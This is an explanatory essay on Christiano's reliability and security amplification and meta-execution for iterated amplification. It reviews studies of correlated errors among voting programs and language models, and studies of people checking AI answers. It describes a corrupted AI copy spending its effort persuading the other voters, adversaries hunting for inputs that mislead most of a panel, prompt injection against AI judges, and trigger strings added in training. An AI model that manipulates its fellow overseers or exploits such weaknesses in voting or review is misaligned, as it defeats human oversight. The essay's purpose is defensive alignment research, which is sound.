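If the corrupted copy is no cleverer than the others, they can offset its vote by approving only the better of the two good proposals. That condition is plausible in iterated amplification, because the copies come from the same model and corruption doesn't make a copy more intelligent. But a corrupted copy can spend all its time on persuasion while the others are trying to answer the question.

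### What discussion costs

Ordinary redundancy runs the same computation three times. In Christiano's scheme, each copy also has to explain its proposal and criticise the other two. If a worker has eight hours and the discussion takes two, six remain for the question. Adding more copies gives each worker more proposals to read in the same eight hours.

These extra copies don't have to slow down the finished system, because distillation trains one model to imitate the whole team. This matters because Christiano, in his replies to Yudkowsky, thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make an approach fail if it had to compete with other AI systems. With discussion, each training example still takes more resources to produce, and the model learns from answers that took less thought.

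### Balancing reliability against capability

Reliability amplification therefore reduces capability, while capability amplification reduces reliability, as the earlier arithmetic on large trees showed. Alternating them makes progress only if both capability and reliability increase overall.

The easy case is when voting reduces the failure rate from ε to o(ε), a rate that becomes negligible compared with ε as ε approaches zero, as 3ε² does. Suppose each round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by a constant. Some fixed number of rounds will more than make up for the capability lost in one vote, and together they multiply the failure rate by a larger constant. If ε is small enough, the vote lowers the failure rate by a larger factor than these rounds raise it.

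Suppose, for illustration, that three rounds of capability amplification make up for one vote, and that each round multiplies the failure rate by 11, the number of workers involved when one worker consults ten others. A vote followed by three rounds then changes the failure rate from ε to about 11³ × 3ε² = 3,993ε². This makes the workers more reliable if their initial failure rate is below one in 3,993. Above that rate, each cycle makes them less reliable.

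If benign workers only have an imperfect ability to recognise harmful proposals, voting divides the failure rate by a constant instead. Four quantities then matter:

- *R* is the factor by which one round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate.
- Δ is the amount of capability that this round costs.
- *R*′ is the factor by which one round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate.
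- Δ′ is the amount of capability that this round adds.

After *a* rounds of capability amplification and *b* rounds of reliability amplification, the failure rate has changed by a factor of *R*′^*a* / *R*^*b*, and capability has changed by *a*Δ′ − *b*Δ. To keep the failure rate from rising, *b*/*a* must be at least log *R*′ / log *R*. To increase capability, *b*/*a* must be less than Δ′/Δ. Both are possible only if log *R*′ / log *R* is less than Δ′/Δ, which rearranges to Christiano's condition:

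Δ′ / log *R*′ > Δ / log *R*.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability given up, with reliability measured on a logarithmic scale. The right side is the capability lost in restoring the same amount of reliability.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that capability amplification adds three points of capability and multiplies the failure rate by 11. Suppose also that a vote lowers capability by one point and that *q* = 10%, so *R* is about 3.3. With natural logarithms, the left side is 1.25 and the right side is 0.83, so the condition holds. One round of capability amplification and two votes multiply the failure rate by 11 × 0.3² = 0.99 and add one point of capability overall.

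Small changes in these numbers can turn the cycle's gain into a loss, however. If each vote lowered capability by two points instead of one, the same cycle would lose a point. If *q* were 20%, it would take five votes to undo the damage from one round of capability amplification, and the cycle would lose two points. Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but far from certain. The condition also assumes that capability is a single number that changes by the same amount each time, which is unlikely to hold over many rounds.

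The distillation method affects how much repair is needed. A model that imitates a team with a 1% failure rate will learn to fail 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to choose actions that an overseer scores highly, needs less repair. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and an honest overseer would give a good action 0.9 and a harmful one 0.2. If the overseer fails at random 1% of the time, the good action still averages at least 0.891 and the harmful one at most 0.208. A model that maximised the average score would never choose the harmful action. Real training is imprecise, though, so some chance of a bad choice would remain, and capability amplification would increase it.

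### Where would random corruption come from?

In 2019 Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment that the proposal seems to require workers to have only a small chance of failing on every question. If a worker nearly always fails on some questions, voting makes those failures even more likely, as it does for any step that most copies get wrong.

Average failure rates can hide this. Suppose workers fail 90% of the time on one question in 100 and 0.1% of the time on the rest, for an average of about 1%. Three-way voting almost eliminates failures on the ordinary questions, but the average falls only to 0.97%. With very many voters, the average goes back up to 1%, because the team fails on every bad question.

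Shah recognised that Christiano had assigned these questions to security amplification, which leaves reliability amplification to deal with workers that stop being corrigible regardless of what they read. He found this more puzzling, because he did not see why a worker would lose its corrigibility completely for reasons unrelated to its input. He objected that if one starts with workers whose inputs are so small that they are always corrigible, and combines them in ways that preserve this, there is no failure probability left to reduce.

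Christiano partly answered this earlier, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's critique, when he listed several pressures that could make a system harmful. One was malign reasoning that arises in the human policy "either randomly or in some situations". He expected both kinds of failure but did not explain what would cause the random kind. Sampling might be one cause, since a language model could on rare occasions begin a reply with a harmful idea and then build on it.

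Failures could also come from training, since an unlucky training run could produce a bad model. But every copy of that model would then be bad, so three copies would be no more reliable than one. Christiano agreed, in reply to another reader, that the scheme relies on independent failures. Failures that come from training are independent only if the models were trained separately and do not share the same flaw.

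That can take a great deal of computation. Yudkowsky recalled a related proposal by Christiano to train a million diverse predictors, compare their predictions, test them against reality where they disagreed, and discard the unfaithful ones. He said this would reduce performance by a factor of a million. Christiano replied that this was only one possible approach, and that a single model might represent the whole ensemble implicitly. But by 2018 he had become "quite pessimistic" about training such a model.

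He now put more hope in verification, or proving that a model will not misbehave, and transparency, or understanding its internal workings well enough to see why it would. Shah asked whether reliability amplification would still be necessary if such methods worked perfectly. It would be unnecessary if they could guarantee good behaviour on every call. Without that guarantee, a vote can still catch occasional bad samples, but only if the other copies do not make the same mistake.

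## Shared failures: when every copy errs on the same input

As Shah pointed out, voting makes errors more likely on inputs that mislead most copies. Suppose a worker errs 0.1% of the time on 99% of inputs and 80% of the time on the remaining 1%, for an average error rate of about 0.90%.

If every call carried this same 0.90% risk, a three-way vote would err only about 0.02% of the time. With this mixture of inputs, extra voters bring no improvement:

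| Voters | Error rate on ordinary inputs | Error rate on bad inputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 80% | 0.90% |
| 3 | 0.0003% | 90% | 0.90% |
| 9 | practically 0 | 98% | 0.98% |
| Very many | 0 | 100% | 1.0% |

The averages assume that inputs arrive at random. If an adversary keeps sending a bad input, only the error rate on bad inputs matters.

A majority vote fails when an input misleads more than half of the voters. *Odds Law* (2026) includes a proof for voters whose errors are independent once the input is fixed. As their number grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and 0 if each is more likely to be wrong. If the bad inputs had misled workers only 40% of the time, enough votes would have removed almost all the errors.

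A common shorthand for shared errors is the correlation γ between two voters' errors. By this measure, *n* voters are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent ones, and never more than 1/γ. In the example γ is about 0.71, so even a million copies are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent voters. But the formula describes how much the share of wrong votes fluctuates, which doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. If bad inputs misled 40% of workers, an unlimited panel would count as about three independent voters, although its majority would always be right.

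### Programs that fail together

Software engineers tried to avoid shared errors by having separate teams write the same program. In N-version programming, all the versions run on each input and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Working from one specification, programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version then ran on a million test inputs.

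Each program was very reliable on its own, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. That is about ten times the 126 or so that their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code, using the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a preliminary set of 200 tests and went on to the million tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. The gap was much larger within each language. Each language's programs had 419 joint failures, compared with an expected 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

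Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, for example, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, while the circle through all three points is much larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents.

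Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program. It failed 10,469 tests, which accounts for 218 of the single-program average of 387. The shared mistake was harder to outvote. No group of three failed more than 419 tests, and the average of 131 is almost exactly what one would expect if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. In that case, a randomly chosen program would have the shared fault 37.5% of the time, and two or more programs in a random group of three would have it 31% of the time. Choosing a better agent would have helped more than voting, since every program by OpenAI's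 Codex that passed the preliminary tests also passed all one million tests.

A single specification with a notorious trap could exaggerate how often programs fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) instead used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, following three kinds of instructions. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and held votes among the rest. A vote succeeded on a problem only if the majority passed every test.

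The average success rate was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. If the programs had failed independently, the gain could have been more than twice as large. The best pair of models reached 0.97, slightly less than the 0.98 that GPT-OSS, the better of the two, achieved alone.

The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary tests. The number of failures that two programs shared was on average 3.4 standard deviations above chance on edge cases and 2.0 on ordinary tests. An adversary would look for edge cases, so the overlap on ordinary tests probably understates the danger.

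Programs can also share a cause of failure without failing on the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs to find out what had gone wrong. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most relied on the same kind of shortcut. These used overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values in the grid were arranged.

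### Models that choose the same wrong answer

A vote can survive a high error rate only if the wrong answers scatter. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much they do by comparing 71 language models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

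Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong options are more plausible than others. It still undermines voting, because the wrong answer collects votes whatever the reason. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and a model from Writer, another AI company, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

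Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, show how shared errors affect a vote among recent models. They gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Gemini scored highest, at 90.5%, while a vote among all 15 scored 84.3%. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

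Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored only about 0.746, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help. Voting would help someone who had no idea which model to trust, but a short test on questions with known answers would help more. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so a method for recognising correct minority answers could in principle have improved accuracy far more than voting did.

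The form of a question, which had little to do with the law, sometimes misled all 15 models. They all missed a question about which authority protects consumers, where the correct option was "both", and one about the composition of Congress, where it was "none". The models tended to choose a concrete, plausible option instead.

Voting among samples from a single model can be even less useful. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They treat each judgement as the sum of a part that all voters share and a part that is private to each voter. Let *p* be the probability that one voter is right, and ρ the fraction of the variation that comes from the shared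 part. Additional voters average out the private part only, so the error rate of an unlimited majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The formula applies when *p* is above one half. If voters are right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, the error rate falls from 20% to 14% and no further.

For repeated samples of the same model, the median estimate of ρ was 1.00, and voting among three samples barely helped. MAKER gained so much from repeated sampling because its model mostly made occasional slips, whereas a model that misjudges a claim or a program will usually misjudge it again.

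Requiring unanimity instead of a majority can offer some protection. A system could refuse to answer, or ask a person, unless all ten copies agree. In the mixed-input example, three copies agree on a wrong answer to a bad input 51% of the time, but ten copies do so only 11% of the time. On ordinary inputs, the ten would disagree only about 1% of the time. The rule helps only because each copy still has a 20% chance of answering a bad input correctly. An attack that fools every copy every time would go undetected, and an adversary who wants to block an answer would need to mislead only one copy. Unanimity is also practical only for questions with few possible answers.

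Li and Hai tested a more flexible version, in which the number of approvals required depends on the cost of each kind of error. This version reduced the cost of errors by about 16% compared with a simple majority. About four fifths of the reduction came from considering these costs, and the rest from allowing for correlated errors.

### People who share a bias

An HCH tree of real people would have the same problem in an extreme form, because every worker would be a copy of the same person, with the same blind spots. Blind spots vary from person to person, but most people share many biases.

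In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people who check an AI system's answers. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated which option was right, then read an answer by GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

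After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. This also happened in a group that could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in GPT-4's argument, whether or not that claim was relevant to the conclusion.

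Participants also performed very similarly to one another. Their average accuracy was 0.73 or 0.74, depending on the group, with a standard deviation of 0.06 or 0.04. Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who worked without seeing GPT-4's answers. The ten also averaged 0.73, but with a standard deviation of 0.12. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored lower than nearly all 106.

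Ten people are too few to establish that GPT-4's answers caused the difference, and the experiment did not include a vote. But anyone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 0.75, and the results suggest that many participants did something close to that. A vote among such people would mostly repeat GPT-4's mistakes. Several workers in an HCH tree could come to share a bias in the same way if they all read one worker's answer before giving their own.

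### What diversity changes

The natural remedy is to use workers who differ from one another. Nogueira and colleagues compared the effects of different models, programming languages and instructions, using the fraction of the gain expected under independence that voting actually achieved:

| What varies between the programs | Three votes, all the same | Three votes, mixed | Five votes, all the same | Five votes, mixed |
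|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Instructions | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

Using different models helps most, but it still yields less than half of the possible gain. Consistent with this, Li and Hai estimated ρ at about 0.6 for models from different families, compared with 1.00 for repeated samples of one model. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for small models that judged whether answers were correct. The ten possible three-member juries drawn from its five best judges scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, and the best jury beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

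Choosing models from different companies is not enough to prevent shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on errors by only 2.2 percentage points in the first collection of questions and 6.6 points in the second, compared with average agreement rates of 60% and 42%.

A panel can also look more diverse than it is. If ten of its members belong to one family and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to about 1.1 independent voters but cast ten votes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) addresses this by giving each family a single vote, which its members decide among themselves. The method helps when families differ in size and each is right more often than wrong, but it does not protect against mistakes that most families share.

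In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to tell which models will fail differently. They compressed models' answers to open-ended questions, separately and in pairs. Texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the space saved indicates how alike the models are. Tieman and Markou then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests, on a scale where 0 is the rate expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

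Among 38 models, the most similar pairs by this measure scored 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. Differences in what the answers meant had almost no effect, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139. A designer could use compression to select voters, but Tieman and Markou studied pairs of models and did not test whether panels chosen this way would vote better.

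Giving the same model different instructions has shown little benefit. In *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), one model made eight attempts at each of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems and voted on the answers. With identical instructions, it solved 39.3 problems on average. With three different mixtures of strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards from the goal, it solved 40, 40 and 38. These differences are within the variation between identical runs, and the alternative strategies were mostly weaker when the model used them alone.

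Instructions may matter more for people. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question an AI system about its answers. Half first read AI-written arguments for both options. They moved less towards the system's preferred answer than the others did and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better. The researchers caution that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate ways of helping people check AI systems.

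Knight and Leveson's experiment remains a warning about relying on different people to avoid shared failures. Their programmers worked separately at two universities and still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. Neither their experiment nor its successor shows what effect different specifications would have, because every programmer and agent worked from the same one. Ron and colleagues traced a few failures to an ambiguity in how the specification defined an angle, which a second, differently worded specification might have exposed. Rewording would probably help less with the circle mistake, since the requirement was clear and the geometry was the difficult part. In an HCH tree, the equivalent of a new specification would be giving the same workers a different set of subquestions.

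None of these experiments tested a diverse panel against an adversary. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that the panel's vote stays correct if more than half of its models keep giving the correct verdict under every change the adversary can make to an input. Committees of models have also made AI judges more resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. An attack designed for one model may fail on the others, so diversity can make a successful attack harder to find.

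An adversary can test each candidate input on a whole panel of diverse workers, and needs to fool only a majority of them. A designer who relies on diversity need not assume that every worker is benign on every input, but must still assume that most are benign on each one. Measuring how much workers' errors overlap on average cannot establish this, because a panel may do well on thousands of test questions and still have one input that misleads most of its members.

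Iterated amplification makes diversity harder to preserve, because distillation replaces the panel with copies of one model, whose errors would again be almost perfectly correlated. Training several different models in every round would not fully solve this, because if they all learned from the same panel's answers, they would also learn its majority's mistakes.

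## Security amplification and meta-execution

Every member of a diverse panel still reads the whole input. Christiano proposed defending against attacks by changing what each worker reads. In 2016 he described the problem as turning a worker's policy into a new one for which it is much harder to find an input that causes bad behaviour. By bad behaviour he meant, roughly, a failure to do even approximately what the questioner wants. As in reliability amplification, the new system may be far slower than the original worker.

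### Why difficulty matters more than frequency

The proportion of bad inputs is a poor guide to how easily an adversary can find one. Suppose a worker misbehaves only after reading one particular string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so an adversary who guesses at random has almost no chance of finding it. But if the worker's replies become slightly stranger with every correct letter, the adversary can work out the string one letter at a time, in at most 520 tries, even though bad inputs are just as rare.

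Christiano wanted the difficulty of finding a bad input to grow exponentially, so that in practice nobody would ever come across one. Each round of security amplification therefore has to multiply that difficulty. If an attack takes a day to find at first, doubling that time each round brings it to almost three million years after 30 rounds, while adding a day each round brings it to only about a month.

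There is no single measure of how difficult a bad input is to find, because one that is easy to find for someone who knows the worker well may be hard to find for a program that tries random strings. Christiano required only that difficulty increase substantially on some reasonable measure, and later suggested one based on how improbable a question is. The worker also has to be fairly secure to begin with, because if random inputs often cause bad behaviour, there is little security to amplify. He thought people met this condition, because a careful person can answer questions in a way that other people cannot reliably exploit.

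Christiano did not count as security amplification the obvious defense of finding a worker's weaknesses and warning about them. A weak system may need protection long before it can discover its own weaknesses. The designers would also have to find every weakness, because an adversary needs only one, and an adversary cleverer than the designers may find some that they miss.

### What repeated rounds would remove

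Christiano hoped that alternating security amplification with distillation would gradually remove the vulnerabilities a model inherits from the person it imitates, even if the models did not become more capable.

This process can only remove vulnerabilities that came from the person. Training can add others, such as a nonsense string that no person would react to but that triggers bad behaviour in the model. Some models may also be unable to represent or learn a secure policy.

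Distillation keeps the amount of computation from multiplying with every round. But to distill safely, the overseer must know enough about what the new model is doing to judge it, and security amplification does not provide that knowledge. Christiano calls this requirement informed oversight.

If security amplification worked, it would produce an evaluator whose mistakes were very hard to find. Such an evaluator could safely guide a search through a very large number of possible actions, even if its ability were modest.

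### How meta-execution works

In an ordinary HCH tree, the root worker reads the whole question. In meta-execution, which Christiano proposed, the root worker instead reads a short message with pointers to other messages that hold the details. The worker can mention a pointer or pass it on without reading the message it points to.

A message consists of text and pointers, and each pointer leads to another message or to a worker. The process starts with a message such as "What should a system in state [s] do after receiving input [i]?" The worker who receives it can do four things:

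- follow a pointer and read the message behind it
- create a new worker
- send a message to a worker and read the reply
- send back an answer, which ends the task.

A short message can represent an object of any size. A list, for example, can be the message "the list with first element [a] and remaining elements [b]", where [b] points to another message of the same form. Pointers to workers also let a message convey a judgement that nobody has put into words. For example, a worker can ask for the smallest element of a list "according to [c]", where [c] is a worker who can compare any two elements.

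Nothing in the system ever changes, including the workers. A worker who sorts a list returns a new list and leaves the old one as it was. When a worker answers a question, the system keeps the original worker, who has not seen the question, and adds a copy who remembers both the question and the answer. Either can receive the next message. Christiano chose this design because workers who could alter shared objects would need to know how everyone else was using them. If nothing changes, a worker only has to reply accurately and helpfully to the message at hand.

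Each worker also has a budget of operations. The first worker might start with a billion, and reading or sending a message uses one. A worker who sends a question must give the recipient part of the budget, and the recipient can return whatever is left. For example, a worker with 100 operations who sends a question with 40 of them has 59 left. A worker who runs out must reply immediately, although the reply can be a request for more.

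At the end, an ordinary program turns the final message into an action. It asks a worker for the first character of the output, then for the rest of the string, and so on. To identify a character, it asks whether the character's numerical code is zero and whether it is even, then asks the same about half the number, rounded down, until the number reaches zero. Identifying the letter "n", whose code is 110, takes 15 yes-or-no questions. If a reply is neither "yes" nor "no", the program asks again. Finally, it asks what state the system should be in and stores the reply, which needs no translation because it is already a message.

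### One sentence, many workers

Take the sentence "Ann is not playing solitaire". The first worker receives the question "What does the sentence with list of words [w] mean?" and sees none of the five words. In a method that Christiano sketched in a later discussion, the worker divides the list in two, asks other workers what each part means, and combines their replies. The other workers do the same until each part is a single word, which one worker reads. The replies might look like this:

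| Part of the sentence | What the worker sees | What the worker sends back |
|---|---|---|
| solitaire | the word "solitaire" | a noun with meaning [a] |
| playing | the word "playing" | a verb with meaning [b] |
| playing solitaire | a verb with meaning [b] and a noun with meaning [a] | the action of doing [b] with [a] |
| not playing solitaire | a negation and an action [c] | the property of not doing [c] |
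| is not playing solitaire | the present tense and a property [d] | the property of having [d] now |
| the whole sentence | a person [e] and a property [f] | the claim that [e] has the property [f] |

The workers who handled "Ann", "is" and "not" each saw only one word. The worker who handled "not playing solitaire" knew only that the phrase was about not doing something. If the next question is whether Ann is free to talk, a worker can ask whether someone with property [f] is likely to be busy, and other workers can follow the pointers as far as they need.

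This process is very slow because the first worker doesn't know where to divide the list and has to try every place, comparing how plausible the resulting meanings are. If every worker does this without sharing replies, a phrase of *n* words takes 3^(*n* − 1) questions about meaning, or 81 for this five-word sentence. Christiano followed one path through a 20-word sentence about restless schoolchildren. The complete tree would take about 1.16 billion questions, and he acknowledged that working through it would take an exponential amount of work. Storing the replies would greatly reduce the number of questions, because a 20-word sentence contains only 210 stretches of consecutive words.

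Meta-execution may improve security because workers read only what other workers have written, except for those who look at small pieces of the input. An adversary controls the input, but the workers decide how to represent it and try not to write anything that would make another worker misbehave. Christiano hoped that an adversary would have to work harder to overcome those decisions. He tested this hope on three vulnerabilities, looking for one that meta-execution would not make much harder to exploit.

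### A phrase that triggers failure

Christiano uses "not playing solitaire" as an example of a harmful phrase. Suppose a worker fails when they read the phrase or even think of it. Revealing it one letter at a time would not help, because a worker who had seen "not playing so" might guess the rest and fail.

In the table, no worker sees the whole phrase. But answering a question about the sentence may take thousands of further messages, and any of them might contain the phrase. The workers cannot avoid a phrase that they don't know is harmful. Christiano suggested that they treat the input with suspicion and vary their own wording at random. The adversary would then have to create a situation in which a worker was likely to choose exactly those words, rather than just include them in the input.

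Suppose random wording leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that a worker meets the phrase while answering any one question. Over 10,000 questions, at least one worker will almost certainly fail. Voting can reduce this risk if several copies answer each question and choose their wording independently. With three copies, the chance that two fail on the same question is about three in a million, or 3% over all 10,000 questions. With five copies, the chance that a majority fails on any of the 10,000 questions is 0.01%. Randomisation can therefore turn an attack into random failures, which reliability amplification can repair. This is one possible answer to Shah's question about where random corruption would come from.

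The defence depends on the harmful phrase being unusual. If a worker failed on "one more", varying the wording would not keep those words out of a long computation, and Christiano would consider that worker too insecure to start with. A single harmful word is also a problem, because some worker has to read each word. Varied wording also doesn't help against a harmful idea that survives paraphrase. Even with a rare phrase, an adversary might be able to build a story in which that phrase was by far the most natural thing to write.

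Christiano did not expect workers to go through long texts word by word. In one round, a model could learn to handle sentences safely by imitating a group of workers that splits each sentence into words. In the next round, a group could split a 1,000-word message into sentences and give each whole sentence to that model.

### An argument that convinces too easily

Christiano was fairly comfortable letting a good worker read other people's arguments, which he expected to make the worker's beliefs more accurate. He worried instead about arguments from a much more powerful intelligence. Splitting the text into words does not protect against these, because somebody eventually has to judge the argument.

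Meta-execution would therefore have to split up the judging as well. A worker might have to decide whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] without seeing what any of the three says. Some rules work at this level. For example, if [a] is better than [b], and [b] is better than [c], then [a] is better than [c], whatever they are. A worker who applies this rule can't be swayed by a seductive description of [a]. Christiano believed that people could find procedures at least slightly more abstract than reading the argument and consulting their intuition, and that these would be more accurate. He considered this largely a question for experiments.

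Abstraction can also hide a mistake. According to an old joke, a sandwich is better than nothing, and nothing is better than a long life, so a sandwich is better than a long life. With pointers in place of the words, this argument has the valid form above. The mistake is to treat "nothing" as the name of a thing. A worker who checks only the form cannot see this, but anyone who reads the whole argument notices at once that something is wrong.

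Christiano described two ways a bad argument could survive meta-execution. First, a worker might approve a faulty step because something about it was unreasonably convincing. Another round of security amplification could then split the step further. Second, the steps might mislead the worker who reviews them as a whole. In the worst case, the argument would convince a worker who read it, the record of how it did so would convince a worker who reviewed that record, and so on at every further level of review. Christiano called this a kind of fixed point. It would limit security, because no number of further rounds could make finding an attack harder than finding this one argument.

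Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example, and was not sure that an argument that passes every level of review would be an attack at all. If you learned that you were going to hear an argument, evaluate it correctly and come to believe its conclusion, you would accept the conclusion straight away. On Christiano's account, an evaluation is wrong if you would reject it once you fully understood how it worked. An argument that passes every level of review therefore seems to convince people for reasons they endorse.

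But passing every review only shows that a set of beliefs is consistent. For example, an argument might persuade a worker to trust a certain adviser on every subject, including whom to trust. If the worker then reviews that decision, they will consult the adviser, who approves, and a review of the review will go the same way. A careful worker would spot a circular argument this simple, but a much cleverer adversary might be able to spread one over thousands of small steps, each of which looks harmless to the only worker who sees it.

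Christiano thought meta-execution was much more likely to fail for a mundane reason: workers might be unable to evaluate arguments this way and have to read them directly. People who follow a long argument change their minds partly in ways they cannot put into words. If each worker thinks for ten minutes and passes on only what they can write down, the group may fail to be persuaded by good arguments as well as bad ones.

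### An intuition that cannot be split

Splitting has to stop somewhere. A person may immediately answer a question that takes 20 seconds to ask, without knowing where the answer came from. Most such intuitions may be sound, but a few may be badly wrong. Christiano imagines a worker who panics over a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational answer. An adversary can try to make an important decision depend on one of the bad intuitions.

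Since nobody can inspect the intuition directly, the other workers have to provide the defence. They can ask many versions of the question with the details changed at random, or look for general reasons why intuition might be unreliable in such a case. They can also treat the reaction as one piece of evidence. Suppose they initially give an alarming claim a 0.1% chance of being true, and a worker is ten times as likely to panic if it is true as if it is false. The panic then raises their estimate to about 1%, which may justify more investigation, but the claim is still probably false.

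This works only if the workers don't count the same evidence several times. If an adversary supplied three thought experiments that all exploited one flaw, and the workers treated the three reactions as independent, the chance would rise to 50%. Changing the details is similarly limited, because it removes errors that depend on the details but not errors in the underlying intuition.

Christiano responded that if an intuition survived all these checks, it would no longer be clear why anyone should call it a vulnerability. That seems too generous, because the circle mistake was still a mistake even though many of the missile-launch programs shared it. An error that persists through every variation is harder to detect, which makes it more useful to an adversary.

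### Why meta-execution alone is not enough

In 2016, Christiano's greatest doubt was whether meta-execution could work at all while keeping the system aligned with the person it served. In a note he later added to his proposal, he wrote that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible. But he also wrote, without giving a reason, that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work".

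In the 2018 post *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He mentioned that an earlier reader comment had changed his thinking about security amplification and forced him to lower his overall goals, although he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form. He also awarded $3,000 to Eric Langlois, who had argued that a group of workers could end up running any program hidden in the input, but he described that argument only as a reason to expect more difficulty.

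A more likely reason is that people cannot split up some of their abilities, as Christiano accepts in *Universality and security amplification*. His example, translation, came from Wei Dai. Someone who has learned to translate from many examples may do it well without being able to explain how, and may need to read the whole sentence to use this skill. Workers who see one word at a time have to rely on dictionaries and explicit rules of grammar.

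Better organisation cannot always solve this problem, as a simplified version of a case Christiano described in 2016 shows. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to find a value is to show the person the whole string. Workers who may see at most ten bits can learn the value for every string up to that length. But because the function is random, they cannot use those values to predict the value for any eleven-bit string, so even a billion such workers could only guess.

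Even without such a barrier, dividing up an understanding may be very hard. Christiano's example is a group that has to write a good textbook on general relativity, although each member works for only one day and has never encountered calculus. Probably no member could understand the theory in that time, so the group would have to write correct sentences about something none of them understood.

Christiano proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway and accept the loss of some abilities. Translations would get worse with each round, until the workers might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. The system would then have to recover the missing skills by learning to use outside sources, including human experts, and weighing each source's benefits against its risks. This would explain why meta-execution cannot work "on its own", though Christiano does not say this was the reason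 for his note.

Replacing a skill with explicit knowledge also creates new shared errors. If linguists are wrong about some construction, every worker who relies on their theory will make the same mistake, however much the wording varies. Such mistakes are also hard to correct, because when a customer sends back a bad translation, any of an enormous number of small answers could be responsible. A worker who sees only fragments can't notice when an intermediate result sounds wrong, as a programmer who speaks both languages can.

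### Tests with people

Researchers can test meta-execution without waiting for advanced AI, because people can act as the workers. Christiano proposed two experiments in 2016. The first would test whether people can evaluate arguments and make decisions through pointers at least as well as they do directly. In the second, the experimenters would choose a simple idea and test whether a group could make decisions without any worker encountering it, even when an adversary chose the input.

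Christiano had experimented informally with meta-execution the summer before, in a programming project called dwimmer. This made him significantly more optimistic about his claims, though he was unsure whether meta-execution was a practical way to automate programming in the near future. He also published a demonstration program that lets the user act as a worker. He reported no measurements from either and did not describe any attempt to attack the system.

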